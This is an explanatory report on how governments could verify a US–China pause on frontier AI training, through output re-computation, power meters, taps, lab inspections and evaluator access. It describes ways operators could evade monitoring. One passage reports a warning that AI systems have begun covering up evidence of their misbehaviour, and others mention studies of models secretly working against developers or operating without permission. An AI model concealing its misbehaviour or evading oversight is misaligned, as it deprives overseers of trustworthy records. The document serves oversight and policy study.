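The number of outputs checked matters far more than the share, so 3,000 checks are as informative about a trillion outputs as about a billion. At 1,000 checks a day, an operator who falsified 0.1 percent of outputs would have a 63 percent chance of being caught on the first day and a 99.9 percent chance within a week. These figures assume that the operator commits to its records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose, and that a check always exposes a false output.

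Rounding makes that second assumption harder to meet. Chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and the workload, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Even an honest operator's outputs might not match exactly. If inspectors accept near matches, a dishonest operator could hide something within the differences they allow. Clymer reports that prototypes left about 1 percent of outputs unexplained for this reason.

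*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this apparent randomness comes from missing information. Two widely used inference programs gave identical results every time when the chip type, software, number format, division of the model between chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, which operators could avoid. Of the conditions that must stay the same, only the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number per calculation.

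Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of four Nvidia chip types, down to the last bit, on an ordinary processor. With it, inspectors would not need the same chips as the operator, though it is still slow. The experiments covered only Nvidia hardware, so engineers would have to repeat the work for Huawei's chips before American inspectors could use the method across China.

Re-computation requires access to more sensitive material than any other technical method, because someone has to run the company's model on its customers' requests. Cankaya's design keeps the model and the requests inside the operator's building. Each side supplies a computer that it trusts, the computers repeat the calculation, and only the verdict leaves the room. A mismatch may still come from a faulty chip, so the governments would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches before they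 accused each other of cheating.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for that room. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove that a particular model produced an output without showing anyone the model. These proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes instead that inspectors check whether a data centre's work splits into small, separate pieces, as inference does and frontier training can't. They could do this without seeing the company's secrets.

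### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter on the supply cable is cheap and reveals little about the company. If the chips did more work than the operator declared, one might expect them to use more electricity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used Nvidia A100 chips to measure how far inspectors could rely on this.

They found that a meter alone provides weak evidence, because the energy each operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case, a meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could have done in the format the operator declared. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips calculate faster in some number formats than in others.) This is an upper bound, but they hid at least 41 percent in their own test.

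The bound falls to 5.9 percent if inspectors can also re-run the declared work under known conditions and restrict how the operator uses the machine. Power readings are therefore useful mainly as a supplement to re-computation. Kimpson and colleagues left sensors for heat, sound and radio emissions to later work.

### Reinforcement learning, the hardest case

Training and inference differ most when a model first learns from text. They differ much less in reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because making those attempts is inference. A developer could in principle run the attempts on monitored chips and use a small number of hidden chips to adjust the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and acknowledge that caps may not work against it.

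Clymer concluded, after about a week's work on the problem, that existing prototypes would hardly slow training at all, and assumed a developer who kept 5 percent of its chips hidden. That is close to what the AI Futures Project's estimate implies for China. Clymer proposed three thresholds, any one of which would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms:

- **Accounting for more than 95 percent of the chips' computing or memory.** The monitored site could then add little to what the hidden chips can already do.
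- **Wiping memory every few minutes.** An updated model would disappear before it had finished loading.
- **Leaving less than 0.01 percent of output traffic unexplained.** Too few of the attempts would get out for the hidden chips to learn from.

None of the 2026 prototypes clearly meets a threshold, but two come close. Kimpson and colleagues' best case accounts for about 94 percent of computing, just short of the first threshold. Amodo Design's 43-minute wipe is roughly ten times too slow for the second. Cankaya's exact re-computation could meet the third, because rounding could no longer explain a mismatch. With 30,000 checks a day, it would probably detect cheating even if only 0.01 percent of outputs were false. Someone would still have to show that it works on large commercial systems.

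Clymer originally wrote that none of the three was obviously feasible at short notice. After further thought and conversations with others, Clymer later added a note to the analysis saying that developing them quickly is feasible, and that proof of memory and output re-computation are "probably workable". The note includes no test results to back this revised judgement, but the exact re-computation results do support it.

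Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training algorithms that work around any of these measures, if they can find them at all. That would be long enough for a pause of six to twelve months. But Clymer assumes that AI isn't speeding up the research. A company could use its existing models to help find such algorithms, and the opening pause starts only about a year before AI fully automates coding in the scenario's no-slowdown branch.

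Even perfect re-computation would not stop companies from stockpiling training data during the pause, because every output would match the approved model that produced it. Reserving the chips for outside customers would help only if inspectors could also check what the outputs contain.

### Why inspectors would combine methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, describes six layers of verification. Any layer, if fully developed, could check compliance largely by itself, and using several would give inspectors a second chance to find violations that one layer missed.

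| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its own work | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Readings show whether declared work accounts for the chips' total activity | Analysis needs further research and trusted computers |
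| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first layer is unlikely to be ready for a pause that starts soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the secure modes of current AI chips don't yet support work spread over many chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Outside devices suit a short pause better because engineers can add them to existing data centres.

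Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could get around the three technical layers. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation and also cover hidden sites, where nobody has installed a tap or a meter. For example, an engineer who moved from a declared data centre to a secret one could report it regardless of what equipment the inspectors had.

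Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each missed a violation 30 percent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time. Taps and re-computation together offer less protection than two unrelated checks would, because re-computation relies on the taps' records, so someone who defeated the taps would defeat both.

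### The pilots so far

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots under way in summer 2026. Amodo Design is combining taps with re-computation on a rack of H200s, using a statistical comparison of outputs rather than Cankaya's exact one. The startup Lucid Computing runs H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should provide better evidence than tests by the designers, who may not think of every attack.

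Both pilots are far smaller than the largest data centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that work to prepare inference-only equipment is partly under way but that more is needed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that by the project's own admission many essential systems don't exist yet. Friedman also argues that equipment can't remove the need for trust, since each government would still have to trust the declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

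Few people are working on these problems. About 40 attended a workshop in Berkeley that Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first of its kind. They mostly agreed on a basic design, in which devices added to existing data centres record the work and a separate, closely guarded cluster checks it. They also found that China has essentially no research community working on verification for AI treaties. Unless that changes before a deal, Chinese officials would have to judge within months whether they could trust equipment designed mostly by American and British engineers.

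## What could inspectors and logs reveal about a company's research?

Monitoring equipment can show that a data centre isn't running a large training job, but it can't show what the company's researchers are working on. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI progress depends on algorithms and data as well as compute. If governments controlled only compute, algorithms and data would keep advancing.

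How much inspectors and logs matter during the opening pause depends on what the pause bans. If it bans only training runs, research stays legal, and inspectors inside a company would mainly provide a second way to catch hidden training. If it also bans research into more capable AI, as some accounts of Plan A suggest, someone has to check inside the companies for banned research.

### What chip limits cannot show

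Many advances in AI start with very small experiments. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in about a day and a half. Even MIRI's draft treaty would not require anyone to declare a cluster that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

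AI engineers report, however, that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a training ban would leave researchers with promising ideas and no way to learn which ones work at scale. Nobody has publicly established how much this would slow them down.

Research by AI agents is as hard to detect from outside as the stockpiling of training data. An agent designing a new algorithm produces text and code, just as it would for a paying customer, so its work looks like ordinary inference.

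Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. That would make secret research harder to find, since anyone with the weights can run more copies of these systems on additional chips. But inspectors could read everything an AI agent writes, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything an employee writes.

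### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could fill these gaps with people instead of new technology. Under their proposal, called whole-lab inspection, each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to job logs, code, internal messages and records of chip use. They could also work on site, question employees and examine the hardware.

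AI companies already log the jobs on their clusters to keep track of compute, and Choussat and Khoja write that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Nobody could read all of these records, so AI systems would search them for possible violations and people would review the results.

With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that would be very hard to build into hardware. These rules could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, limit how much compute a company uses to run models for itself, or bar AI systems from starting training runs. Inspectors could also read the datasets for a planned round of post-training to see which skills the company wanted to improve. Choussat and Khoja think this could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers developed better equipment.

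Their main precedent is nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. A warhead is easier to recognise than a forbidden line of research, though. Scher offers a precedent closer to daily life in a lab. Since 1978, the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country. But those inspectors work for the American government, and neither precedent involves foreigners reading a private company's research.

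### Following one suspicious job

An invented example shows how the different kinds of access would work together. Two months into the pause, a company's log shows that 2,000 H100s spent six days on a "serving-speed test". That is enough for about 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit for training. An AI system screening the log flags the job because it saved a 2-terabyte file every four hours. Engineers have little reason to do that in a speed test, but when training a model they regularly save its weights in case the run crashes.

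An inspector opens the version of the code named in the log and finds an optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the weights. The team might have switched the optimiser off, so the inspector asks for hashes of the first and last saved files, calculated under supervision. The hashes differ, so the files changed during the job, and a comparison on a computer inside the company confirms that the changes are in the weights.

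Two inspectors then interview the engineer who submitted the job and, separately, the manager who approved it. The engineer says the team was fixing a flaw that let users obtain dangerous instructions, and assumed safety repairs were exempt. The manager still calls it a speed test. Messages from that week support the engineer's account. The inspectors can now report that the company trained a model during the pause and mislabelled the job. They can't be sure whether the manager lied or misunderstood. The two governments still have to decide how serious the breach was.

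A job using 2,000 H100s could easily escape notice. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute, but this one would use only about 0.1 percent of the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025. An experiment on eight chips would be far down the list, so inspectors would have to find it through code, messages or a colleague who told them about it.

### Twenty-eight ways to check research

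Scher's paper, published in June 2026, catalogues 28 mechanisms that could support restrictions on research and sorts them by target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared companies | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, advance registration of research plans | Companies must prove that the checks cover all their work |
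| Declared chips | 5 | Screening what models write, reviewing training code and data, allowing only approved models | Most need development, and none covers hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing companies from building or leaking AIs that can do AI research | They slow cheats down but don't reveal them |

Scher considers four of these straightforward to implement: whistleblower programmes, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed attestations, in which employees from different divisions declare that no banned research is happening. Scher thinks that a highly competent cheat would defeat attestations but that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects.

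For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks of code and of what AI models write. Inspectors would need proof that these checks ran every time and that nobody had tricked the AI doing the checking. Early in a pause, inspectors would probably have to rely more on resident auditors, who need no new technology. Scher ranks resident auditors second among the 12 methods for declared companies.

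A whistleblower programme needs careful design too. Baker and colleagues warn that the inspected state might block or alter employees' messages, or punish whoever sent them. They suggest visits of equal length for every employee, because if one engineer spends an hour with the inspectors and everyone else spends ten minutes, the employer can guess who talked. The two governments could also agree in advance what employees may disclose, so that someone could describe a suspected violation without handing over the company's code.

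Inspectors might discover some small secret experiments later. A company that finds a better algorithm on eight hidden chips will want to use it in a large training run, and most large clusters will be under inspection. Once training resumes, inspectors could review the code for each run and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. This would not catch a company that also had enough hidden chips for the large run.

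### What invited evaluators have been able to see

The closest experience so far comes from evaluators whom AI companies invited in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 to study whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, their written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

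The METR staff member who ran the project describes its limits on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to prepare a fixed questionnaire in which every question had an obvious connection to the risk under study. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the material. When they could discuss it more widely, their peers raised points they had missed.

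The companies could also redact non-public information or leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It needed good relations with the companies to continue. Inspectors under a treaty would need the right to report a refusal, because otherwise a company with something to hide could just withdraw.

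Anthropic has since gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their publications. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR had less access for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

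Deeper access made redaction matter more. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report in March, it found five redactions and thought none had hidden much that would help the public understand the risk. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement.

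OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The specific terms come from the assessors' announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the agreements at length.

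| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
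| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved models, their attempts at tasks and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, over six weeks | A report on released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to give them more access. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can say so publicly. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

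The restrictions on talking to employees matter most for a treaty. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would immediately expose a whistleblower. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

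Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. This right helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't give inspectors access to anything a company has closed off.

METR's access at Anthropic is probably the nearest thing to whole-lab inspection, but it falls well short. Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) made that criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the access began, and added that METR was understaffed and had close social ties to the company. Inspectors from a rival state would have no such ties, but employees would have every reason to treat them as spies.

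Redactions would matter less to a rival state than they do to the public, because Chinese inspectors in San Francisco could report what they saw to Beijing without publishing it. A government that had to rely on a published assessment like METR's would be in a much weaker position, since it would have to trust an American nonprofit about evidence that an American company had redacted.

### Would inspection give away too much?

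An inspector who can read a lab's code and messages can learn its best training methods, its security weaknesses and perhaps something about its military work. Companies and governments would object to showing these to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less secure.

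Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal much of this information. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on Slack. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, hack networks and hide spyware in hardware. On this view, inspection would reveal little beyond what a determined intelligence agency could already get. Scher likewise doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

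The reply is partly right, but receiving all of a company's secrets would help a rival much more than stealing some of them. A spy may get a fragment, months late, and can't be sure it is genuine, whereas an inspector sees the current version and can ask its author to explain it. Anthropic's redactions also suggest it believes it still has secrets worth keeping from competitors. Because American companies are ahead, the United States would probably give away more than it received.

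Plan A limits the loss of secrecy because companies would have to publish nearly all their research when training resumed. Inspection during the opening pause would mostly reveal it to a rival some months early. Inspectors could also do most of their work without seeing model weights or customers' data. But if the deal collapsed during the pause, nobody could take back what the inspectors had learned, and the United States would have lost part of its lead for nothing. Governments could reduce this risk by having an AI system read the code and report only suspected violations, provided both sides trusted the system.

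Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could within a few years if they worked seriously on it. Choussat and Khoja say that governments could start now. They disagree more about politics than technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that verification must protect even very sensitive uses of AI, while Choussat and Khoja assume that governments frightened enough to want a slowdown would accept the exposure.

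Inspectors would also become targets for spies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information but considered both incidents near misses. An inspection team with notes on every leading lab in two countries would be a much more attractive target than METR.

### Incomplete and altered logs

Read-only access shows inspectors what the company's systems recorded. Companies built those systems for their own purposes, such as tracking compute, and a company working with its government could make the systems omit information.

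Tests of how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal AI agents found new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring, and that another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The tests covered defences against AI agents but not against a dishonest company, which would also control the machines that store the logs. METR warned in October that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so a log could be false even when the company is honest.

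Altered records are easier to detect than missing ones. If a company gives inspectors a hash of each day's log that evening, the log will no longer match the hash if anyone edits it later. To find missing entries, inspectors can compare the log with what the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the log accounts for 225,000 and repairs for 5,000, the remaining 10,000, about 4 percent, need an explanation. Network taps and power meters could help show whether those chips were idle.

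This kind of accounting can't detect an entry that was false from the start, like the "speed test" above, or work done away from company computers. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers could work in secured rooms without personal devices. That would partly solve the problem, but it would be a severe way to treat thousands of people who had broken no rule. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such powers for repression or excessive surveillance.

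### How many inspectors, and who would they be?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. If 50 inspectors each interviewed five people a week, they could speak to all 5,000 once in 20 weeks, or to the most important 500 in two weeks.

False alarms could take up far more of the inspectors' time. Suppose a company runs 50,000 computing jobs a day and the AI screening its logs wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors would have 50 innocent jobs to investigate every day. If each took one inspector two days, the company would need 100 inspectors for these alone. Inspectors could ignore the smaller jobs, but those are the ones in which a company could hide algorithm research.

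Few people are qualified to be inspectors. An inspector must recognise an unfamiliar training method in someone else's code and know when an engineer's explanation makes no sense. Most people who can do this presumably work for AI companies, or recently did. Inspectors sent to China would also need to read Chinese and pass their own government's security checks, and the Chinese government would need an equivalent team to inspect the American labs.

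### Who decides what an anomaly means?

Even well-informed people who trust each other can read the same evidence differently. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration in AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This difference remained even though METR had seen a private version of the company's report and extensive internal data, which suggests that access alone can't settle such questions.

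American and Chinese officials would start with far less goodwill. If 4 percent of a company's chip-hours were unexplained, its own government might blame bad bookkeeping while the other government suspected a secret project. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. No government would accept a process in which the other side made the final decision, so a deal would need a joint body or an outside referee.

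The referee would also need the power to act on a suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. A similar clause in an AI deal might deter cheating even if nobody invoked it, but it would do little to resolve the ambiguities that inspectors would routinely find.

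A ban on training alone would produce fewer of these disputes than a ban on research. Inspectors can test whether a model's weights changed, but they have no comparable way to test whether an engineer who makes inference cheaper is also preparing the next training run.

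## Is six to twelve months long enough to set this up?

Published timetables for setting up a verified pause run from about three months to several years. They differ so much mainly because some require more certainty than others. Inspectors could reach the largest data centres within weeks, but engineers would need far longer to build and test equipment that a rival government couldn't secretly defeat.

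### What each timetable would deliver

Advocates of an interim deal propose the shortest timetable. They expect the first decisions to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis more than a treaty negotiation. The US president and a small circle of advisers would spend two to four weeks settling on a policy and reaching a first agreement with China. That agreement would give governments about three months for an emergency programme to develop better verification, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. A durable deal would follow, with more countries and perhaps a role for Congress. Superintelligence would come in a final phase, if governments wanted it and had found a safe way to build it.

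This timetable is short partly because the interim deal does less than Plan A's opening pause. It would hold back only training that could lead to recursive self-improvement, which its advocates think is possible in only a few data centres. Spies, satellites and inspectors would watch those sites, since governments wouldn't have time to learn to trust new devices. Three months is also only the time that advocates hope to gain, and nobody has shown that a durable system would be ready by the end of it.

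Plan A stops more training and allows more time. In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says countries in the scenario resume scaling in January 2030. Training stops sometime in 2029, so the pause lasts a year at most. But the project adds that this timeline "isn't loadbearing", because the countries could stay paused until they were confident that nobody could steal model weights. The one-year limit comes from the scenario's dates, not from an estimate of how long the engineering takes.

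In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the engineering would take one to two years, which fits the scenario if the work starts early enough. If engineers started in July 2026, when he published the estimate, the technology would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, before the scenario's deal. If they started in mid-2029, they would finish between mid-2030 and mid-2031, well after the planned restart.

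Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* allows a year's notice for network caps, and probably for re-computing outputs. That year also comes before the measures take effect, so governments one year into an agreement might have had two years to work on verification. By then they might be able to add sturdier security features to the chips.

Building security features into the chips would take longest. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand a competent government secretly trying to cheat. They hope engineers could then add them to existing chips in one to two years, provided governments had already tracked the chips. Less secure versions might be available within months.

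All these estimates assume that someone is doing the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor for existing chips in less than two years. Two years later, there has been little visible progress on that design, presumably because so few people were working on it. The paper also said that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately, and that this access could often substitute for missing technology.

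A government that only wants to know whether the biggest sites have stopped training might therefore be satisfied within three months, but one that expects its rival to attack the monitoring equipment should plan on one to two years of engineering.

### A month-by-month schedule

None of these plans lists the tasks month by month, so the schedule below is reconstructed from their estimates, with informed guesses where they give no figure. The second column assumes that nobody has prepared for the deal. The third assumes that engineers in both countries have already designed the devices and tested them against attack. Month 1 begins when the deal takes effect.

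| Task | No preparation | Devices tested beforehand | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order companies to stop training | Month 1 | Month 1 | Legal authority |
| Declare the largest sites | Month 1 | Month 1 | Nothing |
| Register smaller clusters | Months 1–4 | Months 1–4 | Nothing |
| Carry out first inspections of large sites | Months 1–4 | Months 1–2 | Declarations and access rules |
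| Unplug the fast cables | Months 2–6 | Months 1–3 | Inspectors on site |
| Design the devices and let both sides attack them | Months 1–8 | Final checks in months 1–2 | An agreed specification |
| Produce the devices | Months 7–12 | Months 2–5 | A design both sides accept |
| Install the devices | Months 9–15 | Months 3–8 | Finished devices and an inventory |
| Run a joint trial | Months 13–18 | Months 6–10 | Installed devices |

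The four months for smaller clusters come from the 120-day limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues also suggest a more gradual version, in which governments declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. They warn that a staged process would give a government more chances to hide chips. To speed up inspections, they suggest that inspectors be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

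The dates for installing the devices are based on estimates by Clymer and Alexander. Installers would start with the largest sites, so simple caps could be in place there by about month 12, which matches Clymer's estimate of one year. The full installation would take 18 months, the middle of Alexander's range.

Many of these tasks can run in parallel. Companies can stop training while officials compile the register, inspectors visit the large sites and engineers work on the devices. The finishing date depends on the last four rows, because engineers have to design, produce, install and test the devices largely in that order. If registering small clusters took three extra months, installers could carry on at the large sites and still finish on time, but the same delay in design would push back production, installation and testing.

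Governments could save some time by ordering parts before they had agreed on the final design, at the risk of having to scrap them. They could also require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, as MIRI's draft does. Inspectors don't need the new devices to check that a data centre is off, so a strict pause could begin in the first month. Customers would then lose services until installers reached each site, so every month of delay would do more harm than under a looser pause.

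### Why the devices set the pace

Producing enough devices would be a large job, but probably not an impossible one. If each group of chips behind a bandwidth cap contains 300 H100-equivalents and needs one device, today's stock of around 50 million H100-equivalents would need about 167,000 devices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The AI devices would outnumber the seals by about seven to one. The scenario has four times as many H100-equivalents by 2029, so the number of devices could approach 670,000 unless engineers put more computing power behind each one.

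Installation at the largest sites looks more manageable. The 60 or so sites in Epoch AI's catalogue hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 40,000 groups, an average of fewer than 700 groups per site. Ten teams at an average site, each fitting four groups a day, would finish in about 17 working days. The remaining chips are spread across many more places, and some may have to be moved elsewhere first.

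Some of the hardware already exists. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could build from ordinary parts and deploy in weeks or months, using suppliers who can expand quickly, but no factory has yet shown that it can meet these goals. The United States and China would also each need to design and produce their own equipment. Each government would distrust any processor that it had not made and assembled at home, since the other side might have tampered with it, so its inspectors would want to use their own country's devices in the other's data centres. The slower country would determine when both could finish.

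Testing is the hardest step to hurry. A government could buy or build a copy of the monitoring system and practise attacks on it in secret, then use only those that worked reliably. Designers need time to find these attacks first. They also need to learn how often ordinary faults produce the same mismatches as cheating. The deal could quickly collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but if they dismiss too many, a cheat can pass off violations as malfunctions.

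The governments will also need time to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, which Cankaya wants settled in advance. Engineers can't write it alone, because it determines how much private information a company must reveal when something looks wrong. A joint trial in working data centres would test the procedure as well as the equipment. The schedule allows about five months for the trial, but that is a guess, because nobody has run one between rival states.

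In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that slow progress on verification would make its plan riskier, more frantic and more expensive, but still considers the plan the best response. That may justify accepting a longer pause, but it gives no reason to think the engineers would meet the original deadline.

### People and money

AI verification has far fewer people than it would need. Advocates of an interim deal estimate that fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and that a crisis could increase that number a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. Since false alarms at one company could occupy 100 inspectors, the existing specialists would be more useful designing the system and training others than inspecting.

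A hundredfold increase would mean about 10,000 people. Governments could find many of them in related fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity, intelligence and nuclear inspection. More money would help recruit them but would do less to shorten their training.

The hardware looks affordable by comparison. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. Verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion.

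Cankaya's cost estimates provide a check on these figures. Taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Taps on the much faster connections inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and would probably have to be introduced in phases. At around $10,000 each, the 200 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario are worth $2 trillion. Outside taps for all of them would cost less than $200 million, and inside taps between $4 billion and $30 billion.

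A total below $10 billion is therefore plausible if governments monitor only part of the internal traffic or if costs are near the bottom of the range. A complete system could cost several times more. Even $30 billion would be only 1.5 percent of the value of the chips, so cost is unlikely to delay the pause.

### Starting before a deal

Early work would help most with the tasks that determine the finishing date. In the reconstructed schedule, starting with devices that have already been tested cuts the total from 18 months to 10. Training inspectors in advance would make the first visits faster and better, but would do little by itself to shorten the schedule.

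Advocates of the interim deal instead want today's specialists to concentrate on tools that governments could use in the first weeks, such as satellite monitoring, inspection procedures and records of chip sales. They would mostly leave elaborate devices until after the crisis begins, when far more money and talent would be available. Delay makes sense for work that a larger team could finish faster, but less sense for tests that take months regardless of team size or for procedures that two governments have to negotiate.

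A first version of some devices would also be cheap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Building one now could reveal a flaw that would otherwise take months to fix during the pause. Mass production could wait until a deal looked likely.

The United States could also practise verification at home. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. American auditors could learn how often the equipment fails and how much it disrupts a working data centre. They would learn less about how well it would withstand a hostile government, and Chinese officials would still want to test it themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments set up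 hotlines on AI and that countries with large AI industries share the locations of their large data centres. Both steps would make the first month of a deal less chaotic.

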